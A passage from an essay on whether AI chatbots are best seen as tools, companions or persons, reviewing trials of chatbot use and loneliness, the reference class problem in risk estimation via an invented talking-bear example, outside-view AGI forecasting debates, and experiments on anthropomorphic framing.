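Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, rejects this reasoning, arguing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. His 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, warned that people who mistake seemingly conscious systems for conscious ones will demand rights for them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he has since called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He argues that models will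 become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters.

The argument about control could be right even if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, so it deserves an answer from people who are merely uncertain about consciousness. It applies more directly to what developers teach a model about itself than to Anthropic's ban, which limits what users do. Suleyman's worry about appearances has some experimental support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a month with a friendlier chatbot raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The friendlier chatbot was the same model with its manner adjusted, so the change in manner alone moved people toward comparing it to a person.

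SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that a rule against cruelty to a chatbot might also protect the user, whose habits may get worse with practice, and the people he talks to later. Animal cruelty laws have drawn on similar arguments. Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics, thinks it is better to compare robots to animals than to humans.

In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling points out that people have used animals for work, war and company for thousands of years without expecting them to replace humans. When a dog bites someone, we ask what its owner did rather than put the dog on trial, although medieval courts sometimes tried animals. People also love their pets, and most of us don't think this means something is wrong with the owners. Darling is less worried about people's attachment to robots than about companies that might take advantage of it.

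Her comparison, applied to the man's chatbot, directs attention to how the developer trained it and how the man uses it. The evidence would be its record in different homes, as with a breed of dog. The chatbot would be allowed by default, with duties for whoever keeps it. The comparison fits poorly in two ways, though. Unlike a dog, the chatbot can advise him on his divorce, and its developer can update it after selling it.

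### One trial, several readings

People who hold these views can argue about the same data from a trial by researchers at MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy.

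People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to show problematic use, and they socialised less. The first version of the paper also reported some differences between the assigned groups, but a revised version found no significant effect of group assignment on any of these four outcomes.

The trial is weaker evidence of cause than its design suggests. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how much to talk beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Fortune (2025) opened its report with the opposite explanation, that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so any change over the month could have happened anyway, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points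 out.

On the tool view, these results are mostly reassuring. Neither the voice nor the topic made a measurable difference, and the problems were concentrated among heavy users. The sensible response would be advice about overuse. Someone who holds this view might also object that the trial didn't measure whether ChatGPT was useful.

That complaint is fair, because the choice of outcomes already reflects the companion comparison. Researchers who ask about loneliness and emotional dependence are treating the chatbot as something a person could have a relationship with. Someone who shares that view would see the link between these outcomes and heavy use as a warning, and would want to follow the heaviest users for longer to find out whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

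Someone who compares the product to fiction would expect the correlation between loneliness and use, and would not be alarmed by it. Lonely people may also read more novels and play more games, and few people would restrict novels for that reason. On this view, the missing comparison is with people who spent the same time on another pastime.

A health regulator would refuse to draw any conclusion about safety, because the trial had no untreated group and the participants chose their own dose. Phang and colleagues add that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes, and these are the people most likely to seek support. Under the default rule for health products, the product should not be offered as a treatment for loneliness until someone runs a better trial.

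Nobody tried to measure whether the chatbot itself was harmed. A supporter of Anthropic's rule could search the messages for sustained abuse, but would still not know whether it mattered to the model. Suleyman could read the same dependence scores as a sign of what happens when people start to treat software as a person. Darling's comparison would direct attention back to the man and his neighbours, and to whether the chatbot adds to his human company or replaces it.

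### What later studies found

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative follow-up, which changed the chatbot's behaviour much more than Fang and colleagues had. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

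Warmer versions of the chatbot raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100 compared with colder versions. They also moved users' view of the chatbot about 14 points from "tool" toward "friend", although on average users still placed it nearer to "tool". Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest one. So a developer's choices can cause attachment and change which comparison users make.

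By contrast, the warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence forming. They would expect one extra person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Even so, the warm versions made no discernible difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

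Two smaller trials included people who didn't use a chatbot. In one, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The other trial followed 296 first-year university students for two weeks. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence diary entry, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

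Neither result suggests that a few weeks of chatbot companionship makes people lonelier or cures loneliness. But trials of this size can miss small effects, and a much larger one that took chatbots away from users has since found a small effect.

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and blocked one group's access to AI assistants for two weeks and the other's for one day. Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, and a difference remained two weeks after the block ended. That group also met more people in person. Some described asking family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked a chatbot for, such as recipes.

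Participants knew which group they were in, so those giving something up may have tried harder to see friends. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent against 14 percent), though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for this. The effect didn't depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day, which doesn't fit the simple idea that the heaviest users suffer most. But people who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping.

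In this trial, more than four-fifths of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3 percent of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who thought of ChatGPT as a tool would have had no reason to measure loneliness, and so would have missed the effect.

The evidence over longer periods is only correlational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more socially involved with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so people who were already withdrawing from others might have turned to chatbots afterward.

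### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Trials have partly answered the factual question of whether chatbot use causes dependence. Warm design increases attachment. Topic may also matter. In a further analysis of the 981 participants, Shi and colleagues found that after a month of daily personal conversations, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and their preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. The preferences of people assigned to non-personal topics barely changed. These were stated preferences, and nobody checked whether participants called their friends less often afterward. The evidence that ordinary use increases loneliness is newer and depends largely on the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

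No trial can settle whether attachment to a machine is bad in itself, because that is a question of value. It is easy to mistake for an empirical question because words like "dependence" and "problematic use" already contain a judgment. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by asking how sad people felt when their conversations ended. That sadness would be odd if the chatbot is like a calculator, but normal if it is like a friend. They accept that growing attachment can be healthy, but were concerned because people felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks even as they became sadder to leave it.

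Imagining a perfect trial is one way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. If it showed that the man's nightly conversations left him no lonelier and that he saw his friends as often as before, a health regulator would have little left to object to. The psychologist Nicholas Epley would probably still object, since he told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because "there's nothing there". Part of his view is the factual claim that people don't come away feeling known by someone. The rest of his view would stand even if the man said he felt known.

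Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, also see harm in a chatbot that simulates care, which they call "affective misinformation". Their objection depends more on facts than Epley's does, because it applies when users lose sight of the chatbot's lack of feeling. They would have less to object to if the man clearly understood that the chatbot felt nothing. That may be hard to establish, since schoolchildren in research they cite called ChatGPT "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

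Real users can be as hard to classify as the imaginary man. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group that Liu and colleagues named "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. A clinician may see a problem the users haven't yet recognised, while someone who compares chatbots to companions may see people who have found something helpful. These two observers could agree on every score in the study and still disagree about whether anyone had been harmed.

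People who think one-sided attachment is bad in itself also have to explain why they don't object to a widow talking to her goldfish. They might answer that nobody profits when she talks to it for longer. Shi and colleagues say that AI companies do have an incentive to prolong use, because they reward time spent, messages sent and return visits. That answer makes part of the dispute factual again, since an auditor with access to a company's records could check what the company trains its models to increase.

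## How the reference class changes the estimated risk

Two people who agree on what counts as harm can still disagree about how often a product will cause it. Suppose a company sells 500,000 talking bears, each to a different child, and a safety officer wants to know how many of the children will suffer serious harm in a year. She defines serious harm as any injury or distress that needs professional treatment. The bear has no safety record, so she uses the rate of serious harm for similar products. The rates in this table are invented.

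| Reference class | Serious harm per 100,000 users a year (invented) | Cases a year among 500,000 bears |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | 2 | 10 |
| Companion apps | 40 | 200 |
| Voice assistants | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The highest estimate is 80 times the lowest. If the officer would order a recall at 50 cases, her choice of class determines whether she orders one. Rechecking the counts won't help her choose, because all three could be accurate and the bear belongs in all three classes.

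She might average the three rates, which gives an estimate of about 71 cases, enough for a recall. But the estimate depends on how she lists the classes. If she splits toys into plush toys and dolls, each with a rate of 2, the estimate falls to about 56. If she then adds baby monitors, with a rate of 0.5, it falls to 45 and she doesn't order the recall. Some forecasters weight past cases by their similarity to the new one, but someone still has to judge the similarity.

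### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics could be true, but if John Smith is English and has consumption, the first suggests that living in Madeira would harm him and the second suggests that it would help.

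Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with consumption. Reichenbach saw that this rule can fail to pick a class, because we may have good figures for each of two overlapping classes but none for the overlap. The safety officer has this problem because she has figures for toys and for companion apps, but none for toys that act as companions.

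Frequentists such as Reichenbach define a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class, so they have to name the class first. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people who define probability in other ways face versions of the same difficulty.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so someone has to decide how to divide up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and "the bear is a toy" supports a different probability from "the bear is a companion". On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to specify which features of the bear and the child belong to the set-up.

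Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. They can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then the officer could expect 10 cases or 200 and would have no reason within the theory to prefer either. If they require her beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies she should use.

Hájek's own answer is that every probability is conditional. On this view, the bear has one probability of harming a child given that it is a toy and another given that it is a companion, so the rows of the table don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which row to act on.

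Doctors face the same difficulty with individual patients. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replied that this misidentifies the problem, because a doctor must still decide which objective considerations should shape the credence.

### Narrower classes have fewer cases

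Under Reichenbach's rule, the class should be both narrow and reliable, but these aims conflict because a narrower class has fewer cases from which to estimate the risk. For example, 20 million children might use toys, including 5 million who use soft toys and 200,000 who use soft toys that talk. If the rate of serious harm is 2 per 100,000 in every group, the officer can expect 400 cases among all toy users, 100 among users of soft toys and 4 among users of talking soft toys.

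Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, so a count of 400 cases varies by about 20, or 5 percent, and a count of 4 varies by about 2, or half. The officer could see the count for talking toys double from one year to the next even if the toys hadn't changed. If she narrows the class further, to soft toys that run on an LLM and remember earlier conversations, she may have a few thousand users and no cases.

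A broad class has a different problem, which more data can't fix. Records of another million ordinary dolls would make the rate for toys more precise but no more relevant to what the bear says at bedtime. The narrower margin of error would also make the estimate look more trustworthy, although margins of error account for chance and not for a badly chosen class.

How far to narrow the reference class therefore depends on the harm. The officer can use all soft toys to estimate the risk of choking, but for distress after a conversation she needs products that generate replies, even if that leaves her with few cases or with adult users. She can use both classes, one for each harm. If the toy rate covered only physical injuries and the companion rate only distress, she would add the two estimates and expect 210 cases.

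### When no harm has happened yet

Suppose the manufacturer places bears in 300 homes for a year and no child comes to serious harm. The company might call the bear safe, but such a small trial could easily miss a rare harm. Under a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*, if no events occur in n independent cases, the upper 95 percent bound on the chance of an event is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each child has a chance p of coming to harm, the chance that all n children escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

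(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, more than 95 percent of such trials would have included at least one case.

The bound for 300 homes is 3/300, or 1 percent. That would mean 5,000 cases a year among 500,000 bears, 25 times the companion estimate. A trial with no cases is therefore consistent with every rate in the table and with far higher ones.

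With 12 homes, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/12, or 25 percent. The exact bound is about 22 percent, because the rule is less accurate for small groups. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states the rule for groups larger than 30. It advises doctors to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications or have not yet had a disaster themselves. A parent who has heard from a dozen happy families should be at least as careful.

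The officer can also use the rule to work out how large a trial she needs. To rule out the companion rate of 40 per 100,000, she would need about 7,500 children with no cases among them. She would need 150,000 children to rule out the toy rate and 600,000 to rule out the voice assistant rate, which is more than the number of bears sold.

These figures assume that the children's risks are independent, which is doubtful for a product that runs on shared software. One faulty update could affect every bear on the same night. After such an update, results from three hundred children who used last year's version would not be reliable evidence about the current one.

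Adding the bounds together can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the sum is more pessimistic than a 95 percent bound. Suppose the officer lists ten kinds of serious harm, gives each a bound of 1 percent, and adds them to get 10 percent. Because none of the ten occurred in the 300 homes, the bound for all of them together is still 1 percent.

Comparisons between products have a similar fault. If 3 of 30,000 voice assistant users were harmed, the observed rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. Comparing that with the bear's bound of 1 in 100 would make the bear look a hundred times as dangerous, when the main difference is that fewer people have tested it.

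Cautious bounds can therefore lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Under the approach it recommends, the officer would state what she believed before the trial (her *prior*), including what she knew from similar products, and then revise that belief based on the results.

She can't avoid this by claiming to know nothing, because statisticians have more than one way to represent ignorance. One common choice is to start as if she had already seen one harmed child and one unharmed child. After 12 harmless cases, the estimated risk is then 1/14, or about 7 percent. Another is to start with half a case of each, which gives 0.5/13, or about 4 percent. Basing the prior on similar products at least makes her assumptions explicit, but she then has to choose a reference class.

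### Counting harms and counting users

Each row of the table predicts a different number of cases, so counting cases over time should show the officer which class fits, provided that cases are reliably reported. If 200 children a year need treatment, a proper count will show far more than the 10 expected from the toy rate. But suppose parents report physical injuries reliably and only 5 percent of cases in which a conversation distressed a child. If there are 200 cases of distress, the officer receives 10 reports. That matches the toy rate, so she may conclude that she chose the right class.

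The definition of harm can also change from one class to another. A rate for toys might count hospital visits, one for companion apps might count users who said in a survey that they felt worse, and one for voice assistants might count complaints to the manufacturer. The officer chose one definition for the bear, but the older figures may be based on others. Part of the gap between 2 and 40 might only reflect how hard the people who collected each figure looked for harm.

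The number of users is just as uncertain. If the companion rate counts everyone who ever opened an account, and only a quarter of them still use the app, the rate among active users is 160 per 100,000 instead of 40. For half a million bears in regular use, the estimate rises from 200 cases to 800.

Measuring risk per hour of use instead of per child can even reverse the order. Suppose the average child spends 100 hours a year with the toys in the table and 10 hours with a voice assistant. The rate would then be 2 cases per 10 million hours for the toys and 5 for voice assistants, making voice assistants more dangerous per hour even though they are safer per child. The hourly rate is probably the better guide for a bear that a child takes to bed every night.

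### The outside view

Forecasters take the *outside view* when they estimate from similar past cases, and the *inside view* when they estimate from the details of the case itself, such as the plan and its obstacles. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew this distinction from a project of his own. In the 1970s, he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of good progress, the team estimated that it needed about two more years.

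Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how long similar teams had taken. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't thought to use it. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

The economist Robin Hanson wanted people to use the outside view much more widely. In *Beware the Inside View* (2007), he described doing a jigsaw puzzle and becoming convinced that many pieces were missing, since he had tried every piece in every place. He reminded himself how unlikely that was and kept going, and only one piece turned out to be missing. He suggested that most ways of overcoming bias similarly involve an outside view overruling an inside one.

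Hanson quoted a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view much more likely than the inside view to produce a realistic estimate when people use both with equal skill. They also called the outside view a conservative approach that will fail to predict extreme and exceptional events. This is a serious limitation when the subject is new.

Hanson used earlier jumps in economic growth as the reference class for the arrival of machines as capable as humans. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he noted that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia. After the Industrial Revolution, it came to double about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast. He thought another similar jump could bring a doubling time of weeks.

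Hanson also used these transitions to predict who would benefit. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because knowledge spread and the countries depended on one another. His 2008 essay *Outside View of Singularity* concludes that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, and that a single AI project in a basement would not take over the world.

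The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death, and he accuses anyone who mentions a difference between the two cases of making excuses. The critic asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight itself the next day. Plato thinks life obviously belongs with cyclical processes, but he has no way to show it.

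Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works when the same kind of process has produced many similar cases, as with textbooks or Christmas shopping, and fails when the cases have different internal workings. He points out that engineers landed a spacecraft on the moon with no record of earlier landings, because they understood the parts and could calculate how those parts would behave together. People who disagree about causes can at least test their predictions, but two people who start from different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to proceed.

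Yudkowsky later called arguments over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". One person had grouped the expected AI transition with predictions of a new world, which that person believed had never come true. Hanson grouped it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group it with the origins of life and human intelligence, and would expect a drastic break with the past.

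His alternative has problems too. In *The Weak Inside View*, he used causal reasoning to predict that AI would bring a qualitative speedup, but admitted that he didn't know how to continue the argument with someone who simply extended the existing graph. At the end of his dialogue, Plato also makes the good point that people who argue about causes may only end up agreeing on something foolish, and that a rough comparison with past cases could still be more accurate than a detailed theory.

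Hanson's record gives the critics some support. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the current AI boom resembled earlier ones from the outside. Progress since then has made a century look much too long. One poor forecast doesn't discredit a method, but it shows that a long record of past booms can mislead when the latest one has a different cause.

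The bear falls between these positions. The outside view should work well for its seams and battery. There are fewer close comparisons for its conversations, but companion apps also use LLMs to generate replies, so the two products share a source of risk. The main difference is the user's age. Anyone who applies the companion app rate to the bear has to consider how a four-year-old might react differently, which requires an inside view.

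Part of the dispute may come from the phrase "outside view" itself. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed from memory that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. This worried him because the shared name makes the other methods seem credible, although the evidence in favour of reference classes doesn't support them.

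Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the phrase and name their method instead. He expected a reference class to have more cases and closer similarities than an analogy, and by that standard Hanson's handful of growth transitions looks more like an analogy. One reviewer objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice.

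### One forecast with several classes

Kokotajlo gave Tom Davidson's work as an example of using reference classes properly. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimated the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He left out evidence about how close AI was to that goal so that the result would be a starting point for others to revise.

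Davidson treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. He used four reference classes to choose the chance of success in the first year, then lowered it for each year of failure. The figures for 1/130 and 1/170 in the last column come from applying his formula.

| Reference class | How Davidson used it | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
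| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.52% |
| The same | Cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same | Optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Cautious upper limit | 1/100 | 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Upper limit | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Estimate | 1/170 | 6.4% |

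The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of more than 20, and both come from the first class, which Davidson considered the most informative. So people who agree on a class can still make different forecasts, because they also have to decide which members to include and how much to allow for forgotten failures. Davidson thought the mathematical conjectures were the least relevant class, although they had the best data.

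Davidson's central estimate also rose from 4 to 8 percent when he counted years of work by researchers instead of calendar years, and to 15 percent when he counted computing power. He combined the approaches and settled on about 8 percent, but thought anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible. In a discussion of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader called the idea of a "first trial" useless. Another replied that the reference classes and the first-year chance mostly determined the estimate anyway.

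Davidson's report is one analyst's calculation, not an experiment on how forecasters behave, but his formula shows how long the safety officer's first choice of class would keep affecting the estimate. In its simplest version, a starting chance of 1 in X becomes 1 in (X + n) after n cases without the event. The toy rate of 2 per 100,000 is 1 in 50,000, and the companion rate of 40 per 100,000 is 1 in 2,500.

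After 300 children have used the bear for a year without harm, the toy estimate becomes 1 in 50,300 and the companion estimate 1 in 2,800. For 500,000 bears, that is about 10 cases of harm against 179, so the trial has hardly narrowed the gap. If 100,000 children, a fifth of all those with bears, had used them for a year without harm, the estimates would be about 3 and 5 cases, and the choice of class would make little practical difference.

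## What studies find when AI is described as a tool, a companion or a person

The safety officer chose her reference class deliberately, but a parent who reads a label on a box may not notice that it has affected her judgment. Researchers have run experiments like the imaginary one in which two fact sheets called the same bear a plush toy or an AI companion, using chatbots, office documents and invented products instead. They found that a description can change what people believe about an AI's mind, but there is much less evidence that it changes how dangerous people think a product is.

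### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, reports the best-known experiments on metaphor and judgment. People read a short report on rising crime in an invented city that described crime as either a beast or a virus, with the same figures in both versions. More than 70 percent of those who read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, compared with about 55 percent of those who read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the figures, and very few mentioned the metaphor.

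*From tools to thieves* cites this research as evidence that metaphors can unconsciously change people's behaviour. That is a generous reading, because the participants only said which policies they preferred.

The result has also proved hard to repeat. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two experiments they asked for readers' views before as well as after. They found that the metaphor made no difference. Readers moved toward enforcement whichever version they saw, apparently because they had just read about rising crime.

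Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions on crime had shifted since their original study and that researchers had to account for this when measuring the effect. They reported finding the effect again. They may be right, but an effect that depends so much on how researchers measure it is a poor basis for predicting how a label will influence opinions about a chatbot.

Pooled results suggest that metaphors usually have small effects. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with an average correlation of about 0.07. With an effect of that size, if half the readers of a literal message agreed with it, about 56 percent would agree with a metaphorical version. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis also found a small advantage for metaphorical messages.

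A metaphor's familiarity may also affect people's judgments. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, by Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, reports three experiments with 1,240 people in total that compared novel metaphors, conventional metaphors and literal wording. Novel metaphors changed how readers rated the text, which in turn affected how they evaluated the policies. If metaphors for AI work the same way, a familiar phrase such as "AI assistant" may influence people less than a comparison they haven't heard before.

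### A five-minute video about LLMs

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a comparison can change beliefs about AI. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 American adults without specialised knowledge of AI and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos or none. All the videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. One video then presented LLMs as machines by explaining how they produce text, another presented them as tools by explaining what tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

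Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and those of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, while ratings of bodily capacities hardly changed. Some viewers might have been repeating what the video had told them, but the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities that it had mentioned.

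People who watched the companion video generally doubted that LLMs have emotions, though a little less firmly than everyone else. Their average of 2.15 is close to the bottom of the scale.

The machine and tool videos didn't reduce these beliefs compared with no video. A company might therefore persuade people that its chatbot has more of a mind by calling it a companion, while a regulator who calls it a tool might not persuade them that it has less. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the tool video would reduce these beliefs in people who had already seen the companion video.

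The results for trust were less expected. People who saw the tool video trusted what LLMs produce more than people who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). Critics of companion language often worry that it leads to too much trust, but there is more than one kind of trust, and someone might confide in a companion while still checking the facts it gives.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented LLM named Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, stated both that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned.

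The companion video again raised people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities, but it did not detectably change how much they relied on Theta. Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74 to 77 percent of the time.

The machine video had a narrower effect. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched this video agreed with it 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants. When Theta was consistent, they agreed slightly more often than average. They may have read the replies more carefully, but that would help only with errors visible in the text, such as contradictions. Participants overall accepted Theta's wrong answers about 80 percent of the time, and a video about how LLMs work couldn't give them the facts they needed to recognize those errors.

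### When human-like wording makes little difference

The companion video openly promoted one way of seeing LLMs. Critics of anthropomorphic language often worry about subtler cases, such as a news article that says a model "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these words matter in a study of 815 people in the United States.

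Hou and colleagues edited excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers to make two versions with the same content. The excerpts were about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, and most participants read seven or eight pages of them. One version stated that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

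Before and after reading, participants gave their views on AI's overall effect on society, how well safety testing works, and whether humans could lose control of it. They also judged whether AI would match or replace doctors and teachers, and who was responsible for harms, such as a customer arriving at a closed restaurant because its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. In the combined results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

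The results for LLMs alone are less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly supported an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers), and was inconclusive on five. Those five included loss of control and how responsible the AI itself is for harm, two of the judgments that critics expect human-like words to distort.

Hou and colleagues had the remaining 97 participants read unedited articles about AI's dangers to check whether any text would change people's minds in one sitting. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. They did not change their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive.

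The shift in views about society is more convincing than the loss of confidence in safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. The questions about safety testing changed between surveys, which could explain some of the lost confidence. The articles also mixed arguments with comparisons, including one between AI and nuclear weapons, so the experiment can't show how much that comparison contributed.

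Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, also found that participants were no more likely to trust a product when it was described in human-like terms. They wrote short pitches for eight pairs of imaginary products, for uses such as online health diagnosis. In each pair, one pitch used human-like terms and the other avoided them, and the researchers randomly varied which product was described in which way. The 954 participants were mostly from South Africa and the UK.

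The product's function, in combination with the kind of human-like language in the pitch, seemed to matter more. Participants said, for instance, that they chose a product because it was the lesser of two evils or because less was at stake if it failed. Since everyone had to pick one product from each pair, the experiment couldn't show whether they trusted either very much.

Describing AI in machine-like terms can increase trust in it. *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Public Engagement and Information Dynamics* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of papers that includes a German study by Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger. In one of the study's experiments, 862 people read a news-style article on AI. They trusted AI more if the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and machine-like wording raised their trust further. Chen and colleagues also found higher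 trust after their tool video.

A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found similarly mixed results in studies that varied an AI's voice, appearance or manner. Several experiments found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In a study of people who already used voice assistants, those who saw their assistant as more human-like also trusted it more, but they had formed their own impressions rather than being assigned one.

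### Calling AI a teammate

Employers have begun to call AI systems teammates or employees. Colleagues are supposed to catch the mistakes an AI system makes in an office, so researchers can measure whether the label makes people careless, rather than ask them how they feel.

People don't always see an AI the way it is described to them. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine a job in which they worked with AI as either a teammate or a tool, and then to rate the team's cohesion and their trust in the system. Participants did not necessarily see the AI in the role the story gave it. Employees may likewise resist seeing new software as part of the team when a manager describes it that way.

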